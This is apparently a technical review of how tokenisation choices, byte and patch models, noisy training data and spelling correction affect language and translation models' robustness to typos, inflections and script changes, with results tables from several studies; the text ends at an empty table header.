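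The overlap scores look too high for a simple count of shared pieces. If a typo replaces one piece of a four-piece word, the two versions share three of five distinct pieces, an overlap of 0.6. The measure is probably more lenient than a simple count, so these scores are best used to rank the tokenisers.

Rathore and colleagues tested translation only on clean text. SuTRA scored 5.3 chrF points higher than BPE from Hindi to Marathi and 2.3 points higher from Marathi to Hindi, though WordPiece scored slightly higher than SuTRA from Hindi to Marathi. Stable splits should help a translation system with misspelled input, but the test on altered words involved no translation, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

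## Using characters or bytes instead of subwords

Some models take in text one character or one byte at a time, so a typo cannot break up a familiar subword. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, a number from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, the Turkish *ş* two, a Chinese character usually three and an emoji usually four.

A typo changes a byte sequence only where it occurs. Writing *newst* for *newest* removes one of six bytes, hitting a wrong key replaces one, and swapping two letters to give *newset* changes two. With the small BPE vocabulary, the same swap took the word from one piece to five.

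Bytes also expose regular endings, since *book* and *books* share four bytes, but irregular forms such as *went* gain nothing.

### The cost in length and speed

In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) converted mT5, Google's multilingual text model, from subwords to bytes and measured the extra computation. The mT5 tokeniser averages 4.1 bytes per token, ranging from 2.5 in Maltese to 9.0 in Khmer, so text becomes about four times as long in bytes. A Transformer then makes about 17 times as many comparisons between symbols. In large models, however, most of the computation happens in layers that process each symbol separately, so total computation grows closer to fourfold.

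Byte models also need fewer parameters for their vocabulary. A subword model stores vectors for every vocabulary entry, and in the second-smallest mT5 these take up 66% of the parameters. ByT5 needs only about 260 entries, so Xue and colleagues could use nearly all its parameters for the network itself. They trained both models on the same number of symbols (subwords for mT5, bytes for ByT5), so ByT5 was trained on about a quarter as much text, yet its training took a third longer. On a standard set of English classification tasks, ByT5 did better than mT5 at the two smallest sizes and slightly worse at the three larger ones (90.1 against 90.7 at the largest).

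The trained model's speed depends on the length of the text. ByT5 was about as fast as mT5 at writing out the pronunciation of single words, 3.7 to 6.4 times slower at summarising news articles, and 6.4 to 9.5 times slower at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Xue and colleagues also trained a version with a vocabulary of 47,198 characters. It scored slightly lower than the byte version on all three tasks they tried, perhaps because it used parameters for rare characters.

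### ByT5 on damaged text

To test robustness, Xue and colleagues damaged sentence pairs in many languages and measured how well both models, each with 1.2 billion parameters, could judge whether one sentence followed from the other. They dropped 10% of the characters, repeated 20% of them up to three times, or changed the capitalisation. One change put every letter in capitals with spaces between them, turning "an owl" into "A N O W L". In one version of the experiment only the test text was damaged, and in the other the training text was damaged in the same way too. The table gives the points of accuracy each model lost.

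| Damage | mT5, test only | ByT5, test only | mT5, also in training | ByT5, also in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters dropped | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Characters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Spaced capitals | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

ByT5 lost less in every row. Its advantage is largest for capitals, probably because a byte model only has to learn 26 pairs of upper- and lower-case letters, while a subword model receives a new set of tokens for every word written in an unusual case.

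ByT5's advantage over mT5 is smaller on dropped characters, the type of noise closest to real misspellings. The test is severe, since dropping one character in ten damages a large share of the words. On clean text mT5 scored 81.1% and ByT5 79.7%, so ByT5 is the better choice only if more than about 20% of the text is this badly damaged. When both models had trained on text with dropped characters, that threshold rose to 70%.

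In question answering, ByT5 also led on clean text, by 87.7 to 85.3, so that task has no break-even point. It also scored higher, by 70.0 to 67.9, on questions about tweets, which contain real informal spelling. But its lead was much larger on arithmetic questions about edited passages, so the result on tweets is not evidence of robustness to errors.

Given a word and a grammatical label, such as *eat* and "past tense", the byte-based ByT5 produced the right form in 89.7% of cases across 90 languages, compared with 75.7% for the subword-based mT5. Xue and colleagues had expected heavily inflected languages such as Turkish to gain most from bytes in ordinary tasks, but found no such trend.

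### Grouping bytes into patches

Later designs keep the bytes but run the most compute-intensive part of the network less often. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), built at Meta by Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), has three parts. A small encoder processes every byte and condenses each group of neighbouring bytes, called a patch, into one vector. A large Transformer processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns its output back into bytes.

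A separate small language model decides where patches begin. At each position it estimates the probability of every possible next byte, and from these the program computes the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the guess is:

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p(x_i = v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})$$

A new patch begins when the entropy rises above a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", both the *G* and the *e* after it are hard to predict, so each starts a new patch. The first patch contains only the *G*, and the second runs from the *e* to the end of the name because the rest is easy to predict. The average patch holds about 4.5 bytes, close to the 4.4 bytes of a Llama 3 token, so the large Transformer takes about as many steps as in a subword model.

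A typo makes the bytes after it harder to predict, so it probably adds patch boundaries, much as it adds pieces to a subword sequence. But the encoder builds each patch's vector from its bytes, so an unfamiliar patch such as *tro* does not need a vocabulary entry.

Pagnoni and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short text. They damaged the text in the same five ways as the ByT5 tests did. All three models have 8 billion parameters, but Llama 3.1 was trained on 16 times as much text as the other two.

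| HellaSwag accuracy | Llama 3 tokeniser, 1 trillion tokens | BLT, same amount of text | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Characters dropped | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Characters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| Spaced capitals | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |

BLT beat the subword model trained on the same text in every row, by an average of 8 points on the damaged versions. (The paper gives BLT's average as 64.3, but BLT's five scores average 65.1.) BLT also scored higher on the clean version, so using bytes did not reduce accuracy here. Llama 3.1 came within a point of BLT's average, which suggests that a subword model can gain nearly as much from training on much more text. With dropped characters, BLT still lost 22 points and the Llama 3 model lost 25, so most of the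 damage remained.

BLT's patches depend on a second model with its own training. H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, proposed, learns its boundaries together with everything else. It compares the internal representations of neighbouring bytes and computes

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\right),$$

where $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are learned transformations of the current and the previous byte's representation. If the two point in different directions, $p_t$ is high, and a new chunk begins once it reaches 0.5. A term in the training loss keeps the network from making chunks of single bytes or of whole paragraphs. With one level of chunking, the chunks averaged 4.7 to 4.8 bytes, close to GPT-2's tokens, and the model predicted text about as well as a subword Transformer that used the same computation.

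Hwang and colleagues report that H-Net is far more robust than a subword model on damaged HellaSwag, without any damaged text in training. Later tests of this family of models gave scores only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), an H-Net with 680 million parameters averaged 30.5% across the five kinds of damage, and a Llama 3.2 model with 1.5 billion averaged 27.7%. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports 29.0% for its hierarchical model and 27.7% for a Transformer, even with clean text included in the average. Differences of one to three points between scores this close to chance are weak evidence about robustness.

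### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser

BLT and Llama differ in their networks as well as their tokenisation, and so do ByT5 and mT5. Altıntaş and colleagues built TokSuite (ICML 2026) to isolate the effect of the tokeniser. They trained 14 language models with the same architecture and about one billion parameters each, not counting the vocabulary tables, and gave each model a different existing tokeniser. Tokens that appear in several vocabularies started training with the same vectors in each model. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40% English and the rest divided equally between Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

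The test questions are easy because the effect of an error can't be measured on a question the model already gets wrong without it. Forty of them, such as "The capital of France is" with four cities to choose from, exist in all five languages. Native speakers translated these questions and then altered them to reflect how people write. They typed Turkish as if on an English keyboard, which turns *ş* into *s*, added optional vowel marks to Farsi, and wrote Chinese in Latin letters. Including smaller sets on arithmetic and science, the test has 4,941 items. Altıntaş and colleagues score each model by its relative drop, the share of its clean accuracy that it loses on the altered questions.

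The table shows six of the tokenisers. TokenMonster is an independent open-source tokeniser with 32,000 entries, and Comma is a BPE tokeniser with 64,000. "Word forms" covers contractions, compounds and inflections. "Noise" covers typing slips, missing spaces and errors from scanning printed text.

| Tokeniser | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Word forms, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Average, all categories | Clean accuracy |
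|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 80% |
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 76% |
| Comma | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 87% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 86% |
| Average of all 14 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 84% |

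The byte model had the smallest drop of the 14 models on English spelling and grammar errors, and no drop on grammar errors alone. Its drop on English word forms was larger than average, 0.27 against 0.24, and on inflections it was 0.21 against an average of 0.12. TokSuite counts learners' mistakes, such as a wrong tense or a verb that does not agree with its subject, as grammar errors, so the weak result on word forms mostly concerns legitimate variants such as *Google's* for *Google is*.

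In English, the byte model lost 0.17 on typos and 0.19 on neighbouring-key errors, slightly more than the averages of 0.15 and 0.18. This is surprising because bytes should help most with typing errors. The model did better than average on deleted letters (0.09 against 0.13). In Turkish it had a clear advantage, losing 0.13 on neighbouring-key errors against an average of 0.24. Subword tokenisers split Turkish words into more pieces than English ones, often in odd places.

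TokenMonster was the most robust overall, although its vocabulary was built from English text alone. When it splits a text, it looks ahead and can revise its earlier choices. It also gives a word the same token with or without a space in front and marks capital letters separately, whereas Gemma 2 has distinct tokens for *hello* and *Hello*. Altıntaş and colleagues think this consistency explains its robustness. They found no significant correlation between the number of tokens per word and the drops, so how finely a tokeniser splits text does not explain robustness.

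### Robust models with lower accuracy

The relative drop favours models that start low. TokenMonster's clean accuracy of 76% is the lowest of the 14 and ByT5's 80% is the second lowest. Multiplying each model's clean accuracy on the English questions by the share it keeps gives a rough accuracy on English text with spelling and grammar errors:

| Tokeniser | Clean English accuracy | Relative drop | Estimated accuracy with errors |
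|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 95% | 0.05 | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 | 100% | 0.11 | 89% |
| ByT5 | 90% | 0.04 | 86% |
| TokenMonster | 88% | 0.08 | 81% |

Llama 3.2 and Comma would answer more of the misspelled questions correctly than ByT5, so ByT5 would not overtake either of them at any share of misspelled questions. Altıntaş and colleagues also applied a published algorithm that converts a subword model's predictions into byte probabilities without retraining. It cut the Gemma 2 model's average drop from 0.26 to 0.17, the same as TokenMonster's, but reduced its accuracy on clean questions from 86% to 65%.

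ByT5's low clean accuracy may be partly due to training on less text. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, but a byte holds much less text than a subword, so ByT5 received 100 GB of text and the Llama 3.2 model 452 GB. To check whether this matters, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on identical text. The average drop stayed at 0.24, but all four models used subword tokenisers. Training ByT5 on as much text as Llama 3.2 would take about 4.5 times as many steps and would probably raise its clean accuracy, but it is unknown whether its drops would change.

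The small number of questions limits the finer comparisons. The 1,180 altered English items cover 42 kinds of change, or about 28 items each, so the gap of 0.09 between ByT5 and the average on inflections amounts to two or three questions. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 model from three random starting points, and its average drops were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Thirteen of the 14 tokenisers lie between 0.22 and 0.27, so much of their ranking could be chance. TokenMonster's drop of 0.17 is well below that range. On English errors, ByT5's drop of 0.04 is also well below the 0.09 to 0.12 of the three Llama models. Increasing model size to seven billion parameters helped little, with a drop of 0.22.

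The tokenisers also differ in vocabulary size, algorithm, training text and the treatment of capitals and spaces, so TokenMonster's consistency is a plausible explanation that the experiment cannot confirm. Meister trained a grid of tokenisers that varied only in training text, algorithm and the rules for splitting text beforehand, and compared the resulting models on language, mathematics and code. Running TokSuite's altered questions on a set of models like hers would show which design choice produces the robustness.

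### Patch models and changes of script

Altıntaş and colleagues also tested published models that group bytes into patches on their questions. The one-billion-parameter BLT lost 0.06 on English noise and 0.23 on noise in other languages, compared with 0.08 and 0.18 for Meta's own Llama 3.2 of the same size, and both averaged 0.21. Bolmo, which adapts existing subword models to bytes, lost 0.23 on English noise in its one-billion version, more than any of the 14 models. The comparison is rough because these models differ in training as well as tokenisation, and the small Bolmo answered only 65% of the clean English questions. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that learned byte grouping is itself a form of tokenisation and may fail on unfamiliar strings for the same reason. They mention BPE-dropout as another way to combine the efficiency of subwords with some of the robustness of bytes.

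Byte models are not protected when a writer uses different characters for the same word. A decorative or full-width *P* looks like an ordinary one but is encoded as different bytes, and ByT5 lost 0.53 on such text, the same as the average. XGLM, whose tokeniser first converts decorative letters to plain ones, lost only 0.11. Romanised text causes the same problem. ByT5 lost 0.61 on Farsi in Latin letters, against an average of 0.55, though it did better than average on romanised Chinese (0.46 against 0.60). Thoughtworks' *Do tokenizers fail on informal Hindi expressions?* found that multilingual, Indian-language and byte-level tokenisers all degraded severely on Hindi in Latin letters.

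### Translation

In Belinkov and Bisk's 2017 tests, early character-based translation systems lost most of their BLEU score when the input contained misspellings, much as the subword system did.

*Why Don't People Use Character-Level Machine Translation?* (Libovický, Schmid and Fraser, 2022) surveys earlier work and adds comparisons using newer networks. Papers had often reported that character systems match subword systems, yet competitors in the main annual translation contest almost never used them. In the experiments, character systems still struggled to reach the quality of subword systems. They were also no better at handling unfamiliar subject matter or new word forms, two of the usual arguments for using characters, but they were more robust to errors in the source text. Similarly, the byte model in TokSuite did well on English misspellings but had lower accuracy on clean text.

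BLT provides newer evidence, though only on clean text. Pagnoni and colleagues compared its translation between English and 27 other languages with that of Llama 3, a subword model trained on the same data. BLT averaged 14.0 BLEU into English and Llama 3 averaged 12.1. From English, the averages were 6.4 and 5.9.

The largest gains were in languages with little training text. Scores rose from 4.7 to 12.7 for Bengali to English and from 1.7 to 7.4 for Georgian to English, although translations with such scores are hardly usable. Results for widely used languages were mixed. The score for German to English rose from 41.3 to 42.0, while the score for English to Vietnamese fell from 28.4 to 23.7. Grouping bytes into patches seems to have closed much of the gap in quality that Libovický and colleagues found, at least for translation into English. Testing the same two models on misspelled source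 sentences would show whether the advantage in robustness remains.

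## Training on altered text and correcting the input first

Byte models and grammatical encodings change how a model receives all its text, but two other remedies leave the tokeniser unchanged. One adds altered sentences to the training data, so that the model learns to treat *newset*, which the tokeniser splits into five pieces, like *newest*. The other corrects *newset* to *newest* before tokenisation, which also works with a model that only its developer can retrain.

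### Whether one kind of noise prepares a model for another

Belinkov and Bisk retrained charCNN, their system that builds words from characters, on text in which they had altered every word they could. They used one kind of noise for each version of the system, plus a version with a mixture, and tested every version on every kind. These are the BLEU scores for German to English:

| Training text | Clean | One swap per word | All letters shuffled | One wrong key per word | Real errors |
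|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| One swap per word | 32.7 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| All letters shuffled | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| One wrong key per word | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Real errors | 25.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Mixture of the last three | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Each version handled the kind of noise it was trained on but did hardly better than the original on other kinds. Training on shuffling also helped with swaps, but a swap is a mild form of shuffling. Training on a single kind of synthetic noise never raised the score on real errors by more than half a point.

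Training on real errors worked for real errors, but the score of 34.6 overstates how well, because the same list of misspellings supplied both the training and the test errors. It also lowered the score on clean text by 9 points. The program had replaced every word that had a listed misspelling, so the system probably never learned the correct spelling of those words. This version is the better choice only if more than 30% of the text is as badly misspelled as the test set. The mixture lost 3.5 points on clean text, which lowers that threshold to 17%.

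### Smaller doses and missing letters

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They used the same collection of TED talks and similar lists of real misspellings, but altered the training text much less. Each word had a 60% chance of staying intact and a 10% chance each of having a letter deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped. The program drew new typos on every pass, so the training text included most words both intact and in several damaged forms.

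The table shows how much this training changed BLEU on test text with real misspellings. The share of misspelled words is in brackets.

| Translation into English from | No misspellings | Light | Moderate | Every word with a listed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | −0.67 | +0.22 (2.4%) | +3.39 (9.7%) | +10.85 (39%) |
| French | +0.33 | +1.15 (3.3%) | +3.59 (13%) | +7.95 (54%) |
| Czech | −0.39 | −0.12 (1.6%) | +0.60 (6.1%) | +2.27 (25%) |

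At the highest rate, the German system regained half of the BLEU score lost to misspellings, and the Czech system regained a fifth. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring figures gives a break-even point of about 2% misspelled words for both languages. French has no break-even point because the noisy training also helped on clean text.

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the conflict to the choice of noise. Belinkov and Bisk never deleted or inserted letters in training, although a third of the real German errors they inspected were missing letters. When Karpukhin and colleagues left deletions out of their noise mixture, the German score on the most heavily misspelled text fell from 23.3 to 15.0, close to Belinkov and Bisk's result with synthetic noise. Leaving out swaps lowered the score only to 23.1.

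The amount of alteration probably matters as well. Belinkov and Bisk altered nearly every word and reused one fixed copy of the altered text, and their systems' performance on clean text fell more. The two groups also used different networks, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributed.

Noisy training had no clear effect on the translation of Reddit posts. BLEU fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. We would expect this if about 2% of the words are misspelled, since that is roughly the break-even point. Many of the unusual spellings on Reddit are also deliberate, such as *catho* for *catholique*, and training on random typos doesn't prepare a system for those. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports that training with noise that imitates social media text recovered part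 of the loss on the same collection of Reddit posts.

### Grammatical errors and other languages

Both typo experiments used networks that read characters. Two studies of subword systems found a similar pattern, in which training helps most with errors like those in the training data.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues trained English–Spanish translation systems on sentences with inserted grammatical errors. Training on altered sentences alone lowered the score on clean text by about 2 to 2.6 BLEU points, so they kept the clean sentences as well. Adding sentences with wrong noun numbers raised the score on that error from 29.3 to 31.0, but the score on deleted letters fell from 29.6 to 29.4.

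Their best system trained on six copies of each sentence, one clean and five with different errors. It gained 1.3 points each on wrong noun numbers and deleted letters, but lost 0.3 on clean text. Its scores on article, preposition and agreement errors changed by no more than 0.1. For each of the first two error types, the gain offsets the loss on clean text when 19% of sentences contain the error.

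Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023), in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, tested whether robustness carries over between languages. They trained one model to translate French, German, Spanish and Italian into English and put typos in only the French training text. When they misspelled a tenth of the words in the test sets, this training recovered 77% of the quality lost to misspelling for French and between 19% and 25% for the other three languages. On clean text, the French score fell by 0.4 points and the others did not fall. The transfer could save work for a language with little training data, although most of the loss remains in languages trained without typos.

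Pan and colleagues also found some transfer between kinds of noise. Training on French text with whole words inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced raised the score on misspelled French from 24.2 to 28.1, while training on typos raised it to 37.9. The sharp boundaries Belinkov and Bisk found between kinds of noise may therefore be partly due to the extreme amounts of noise they used.

### Fine-tuning on the inflections an attack found

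Tan and colleagues wanted to protect models against their own attack, MORPHEUS. Running the search on every training sentence would have taken far too long, so they sampled:

1. Collect the attacked test sentences that lowered the model's score, and count how often each kind of inflection occurs in them.
2. In each training sentence, give every noun, verb and adjective a random form, choosing the kinds that are common in the attacked sentences more often.
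3. Make four such copies of each sentence and add them to the originals.
4. Train the finished model on the result for one more pass.

This table compares the original and fine-tuned models, with a new attack run against each. SpanBERT's scores are F1 on SQuAD 2.0, and Transformer-big's are BLEU for English to French translation.

| Model and test | Passes | Clean, before → after | Attacked, before → after | Break-even noise share |
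|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, answerable questions | 1 | 88.52 → 86.80 | 69.47 → 82.76 | 11% |
| SpanBERT, answerable questions | 4 | 88.52 → 86.15 | 69.47 → 82.92 | 15% |
| SpanBERT, all questions | 1 | 87.71 → 86.00 | 73.26 → 82.41 | 16% |
| SpanBERT, all questions | 4 | 87.71 → 87.08 | 73.26 → 84.71 | 5% |
| Transformer-big | 1 | 43.16 → 39.84 | 20.57 → 31.43 | 23% |
| Transformer-big | 4 | 43.16 → 40.60 | 20.57 → 30.82 | 20% |

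The gains under attack are large, but the paper's claim that clean performance survives holds better for SpanBERT than for the translation model. After one pass, Transformer-big gained 10.86 BLEU points under attack but lost 3.32 on clean text, a drop far too large for sampling error to explain. The altered copies probably caused the drop. They outnumber the originals four to one, and each pairs English words of random number and tense with the original French translation, so a system trained on them learns to rely less on English endings, even when they are correct.

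The break-even shares assume that the noisy text is as harmful as MORPHEUS can make it. Real learners' sentences lowered the score of Anastasopoulos and colleagues' English–Spanish system by 1.3 to 2.4 BLEU points. If Transformer-big lost a similar amount on such text, the original would still beat the fine-tuned version, even if fine-tuning removed that loss entirely. The comparison is between different languages and test sets, but it makes this fine-tuning method hard to recommend for a translation service with ordinary users.

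Tan and colleagues also took the mix of inflections for training from attacks on their test sets, so the training suited that attack particularly well. They acknowledge that developers would have to repeat the fine-tuning for each new task.

### One error per sentence

Milder training avoids most of the harm. Issam and colleagues fine-tuned four translation systems on parliamentary speeches with one wrong article, preposition or noun number per sentence. They updated only the encoder, the half of the network that processes the source sentence. As a control, they fine-tuned the same systems on clean versions of the sentences to separate the effect of the errors from that of extra training on speeches.

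For English to Spanish, an error lowered the original systems' COMET scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points. After training on errors, the drop was 0.01 to 0.29 points, and preposition errors were the hardest to fix. On clean text, the systems trained on errors usually scored slightly above the control and never more than 0.07 points below it. The break-even share is zero in nine of the twelve comparisons and at most 11% in the others. These are best-case results, because each system was tested on the kind of error it had trained on.

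An older method pursues the same goal with extra terms in the training objective. Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, found that replacing one word per sentence with a synonym changed 70% of a system's translations. They then trained on each sentence $\mathbf{x}$ together with a perturbed copy $\mathbf{x}'$, minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}(\mathbf{x}', \mathbf{y}).$$

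The first term is the ordinary loss for the correct translation $\mathbf{y}$, and the last is the same loss when the system translates the perturbed copy. The middle term trains the encoder to represent the two sentences alike. A second small network learns to distinguish the representations, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Issam and colleagues' results suggest that the middle term may be unnecessary for simple grammatical errors, because ordinary training on altered sentences also made the two representations more similar.

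Research on language models has so far focused more on the harm from noisy training than on its benefits. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama 2 on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with errors in up to 40% of the training data. Typos in the input lowered scores by at most about 2 points, and grammatical errors by at most 0.8. Wrong answers in the training data did much more harm, cutting Qwen2's sentiment accuracy from 94% to 58%. A team could therefore leave users' errors in its fine-tuning data with little risk. These scores don't show whether the models also became better at handling errors.

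Ordinary fine-tuning does not replace training on altered text. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* reports that instruction tuning raised language models' scores but did not seem to make them more robust to typos.

### Correcting the text before translation

An alternative to training on altered text is to correct the input first, but early results were poor. In 2018, Belinkov and Bisk ran misspelled text through Google's spell-checker, accepted the first suggestion for every error, and translated the result with Google Translate. This recovered 6.4 of the 20.1 BLEU points lost in German and 4.7 of 26.6 in French. It made the Czech translations slightly worse, since the checker often offered many inflected forms and the first was often wrong.

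Anastasopoulos and colleagues combined correction with training on errors. They took the published output of a grammar-correction system for the learner sentences in JFLEG and translated it with both their ordinary system and the one trained on six copies. According to their summary, the combination recovered 1.9 of the 3.1 BLEU points that learners' errors had cost, of which they credit 1.1 to correction and 0.8 to the training. The scores they print for the individual systems show a smaller effect:

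| Half of JFLEG, training data | Original sentences | Corrected by program | Corrected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, clean text | 31.1 | 31.2 | 32.4 |
| First half, clean and altered text | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |
| Second half, clean text | 26.2 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Second half, clean and altered text | 26.8 | 26.7 | 27.8 |

By these figures, each remedy helped a little on the second half, but the combination (26.7) was no better than correction alone (27.0). On the first half, the corrector barely helped the ordinary system and lowered the other system's score. The summary and the printed scores probably come from different versions of the experiment, so the 1.9 points are best treated as an upper estimate.

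### Less to gain for stronger systems

Peters and Martins tried two correctors on misspelled English. One is JamSpell, a small statistical spell-checker that looks at three words at a time. The other is a 1.2-billion-parameter version of mT5 that they trained to correct spelling.

When at least half the words were misspelled, the mT5 corrector raised the small OPUS model's English–French COMET score by more than 40 points. NLLB and Tower improved less, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse, since it could already translate most of the misspelled text. On clean text, mT5 lowered scores by at most 0.11 points and JamSpell by less than half a point, so correction is clearly worthwhile for a weak system that receives many typos.

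The results were different for Reddit posts:

| COMET, English to French | No correction | JamSpell | mT5 | Best of the three for each post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.51 | 76.42 | 76.41 | 78.65 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 78.09 | 77.88 | 80.11 |
| Tower | 80.65 | 79.17 | 79.34 | 81.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 79.68 | 80.16 | 82.16 |

Both correctors lowered every system's score by at least a point. The posts contain few misspellings but many names, abbreviations and slang terms that a corrector can wrongly change, and neither corrector's training data included such text. Correcting with mT5 improved Tower's translations of 29% of the posts and worsened 35%, while JamSpell improved 9% and worsened 24%.

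The last column is an upper bound, because it uses the reference translations to choose the best version of each post, and a real system would not have them. Fine-tuning on Reddit data still scored higher, with 79.37 for OPUS and 80.85 for NLLB. Where such data exists, training on it is the better choice.

### Recent language models and Hausa

English typos are a poor test for current models, which handle most of them unaided. Correction has more room to help in languages with less training data. Wali and Nisioi's *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) studies Hausa, a West African language with about 80 million speakers. Hausa writers often replace the hooked letters with plain *b*, *d*, *k* and *y*, and leave out or add spaces. Writing *bashi* for *ba shi*, for example, changes "the food is not delicious" to a statement about delicious food bought on credit.

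They trained M2M100, a translation model with 418 million parameters, to correct Hausa, using over 400,000 sentences with errors modelled on tweets. It left 1.7% of characters wrong, compared with 8.2% in the uncorrected text and 6.7% when they asked GPT-5.1 to do the correcting. They then translated 997 sentences into English in three versions:

| BLEU, Hausa to English | Original | With errors | Corrected | Share of loss recovered |
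|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 13.58 | 7.90 | 10.34 | 43% |
| NLLB | 36.46 | 26.88 | 30.54 | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.30 | 24.47 | 27.26 | 32% |
| Google Translate | 42.01 | 33.07 | 35.02 | 22% |

Errors lowered GPT-5.1's score by about a quarter, so a powerful general model is not necessarily robust in every language. Correcting the input first helped all four systems but recovered less than half of the loss.

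The benefit of correction also depended on the task. With errors in the input, GPT-5.4's F1 score for finding names in Hausa text fell from 0.64 to 0.19, and correction raised it to 0.37. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 58% to 49% and stayed there after correction. A program added the errors to edited text, matching the amount found in tweets, and the result may be harder or easier to correct than real tweets.

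### Changed meaning, dialect and cost

The corrector's own mistakes carry over to the next model, which receives only the corrected text. A native speaker judged 500 of the automatic Hausa corrections and found 72% correct and 1.4% worse than the original. Most of the rest kept the core meaning but did not match the reference. Wali and Nisioi also noticed that the corrector tended to leave errors, such as a wrong tense or person, when the sentence still made sense. Those errors are the most likely to mislead a translation system, because the sentence looks normal.

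Language models used as correctors can fail more severely. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025) gives examples from Tower. Given a correct sentence about activities at a camp, Tower returned "There are no errors in this sentence." A translation pipeline would then translate that reply instead of the user's sentence. Given a one-line heading about daily life at a school, Tower wrote a letter to parents.

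A fixed output format prevents some of this. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes a setup in which GPT-4.1 mini must return exactly one corrected sentence for each input sentence. The format can't stop overcorrection, which is changing text that was already acceptable, for example by replacing *big* with *large*. A synonym does little harm before translation, but overcorrection is harmful when the text is in a dialect. A corrector that changed the habitual AAVE *be* to *am* would remove part of the meaning before the sentence reached the translation system. Training on dialect sentences with faithful translations at least keeps the original wording in the model's input.

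Correction also adds computation to every request, whereas noisy training adds it only once. When reviewers suggested grammar correction as a defence against MORPHEUS, Tan and colleagues replied that a second model of similar size would double the computation. They feared that institutions with small budgets would leave it out, harming the minority of users who need it. JamSpell avoids most of the extra computation, processing more than 10,000 tokens per second on a laptop, but it restored misspelled text less accurately than mT5 for every kind of typo that Peters and Martins tried.

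## How large models recover words from unfamiliar tokens

A large language model often answers a misspelled question correctly without a separate spelling corrector. Its tokeniser splits *doctro* into *doct* + *ro*, and nothing in the vocabulary links either piece to *doctor*, so the network has to make the connection.

A Transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. If a tokeniser splits *doctro* into *doct* and *ro*, the position that holds *ro* can take in information about *doct*, and later layers can work with a combined vector that resembles the one for *doctor*. Models are trained on many such splits, because tokenisers also split rare words that are spelled correctly.

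Some researchers test this ability on correctly spelled words split into unusual tokens, and others on real misspellings, where the model must also infer which word the writer meant.

### Rebuilding words from single letters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, cut correctly spelled exam questions into single letters. To see whether whole words reappeared inside the network, they took the vector at each letter's position after every layer and listed the five vocabulary entries that matched it best. The recovery score is the share of the question's normal tokens that turn up in these lists. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions, the results were:

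| Model | Accuracy, normal text | Points lost when cut into letters | Highest recovery score in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
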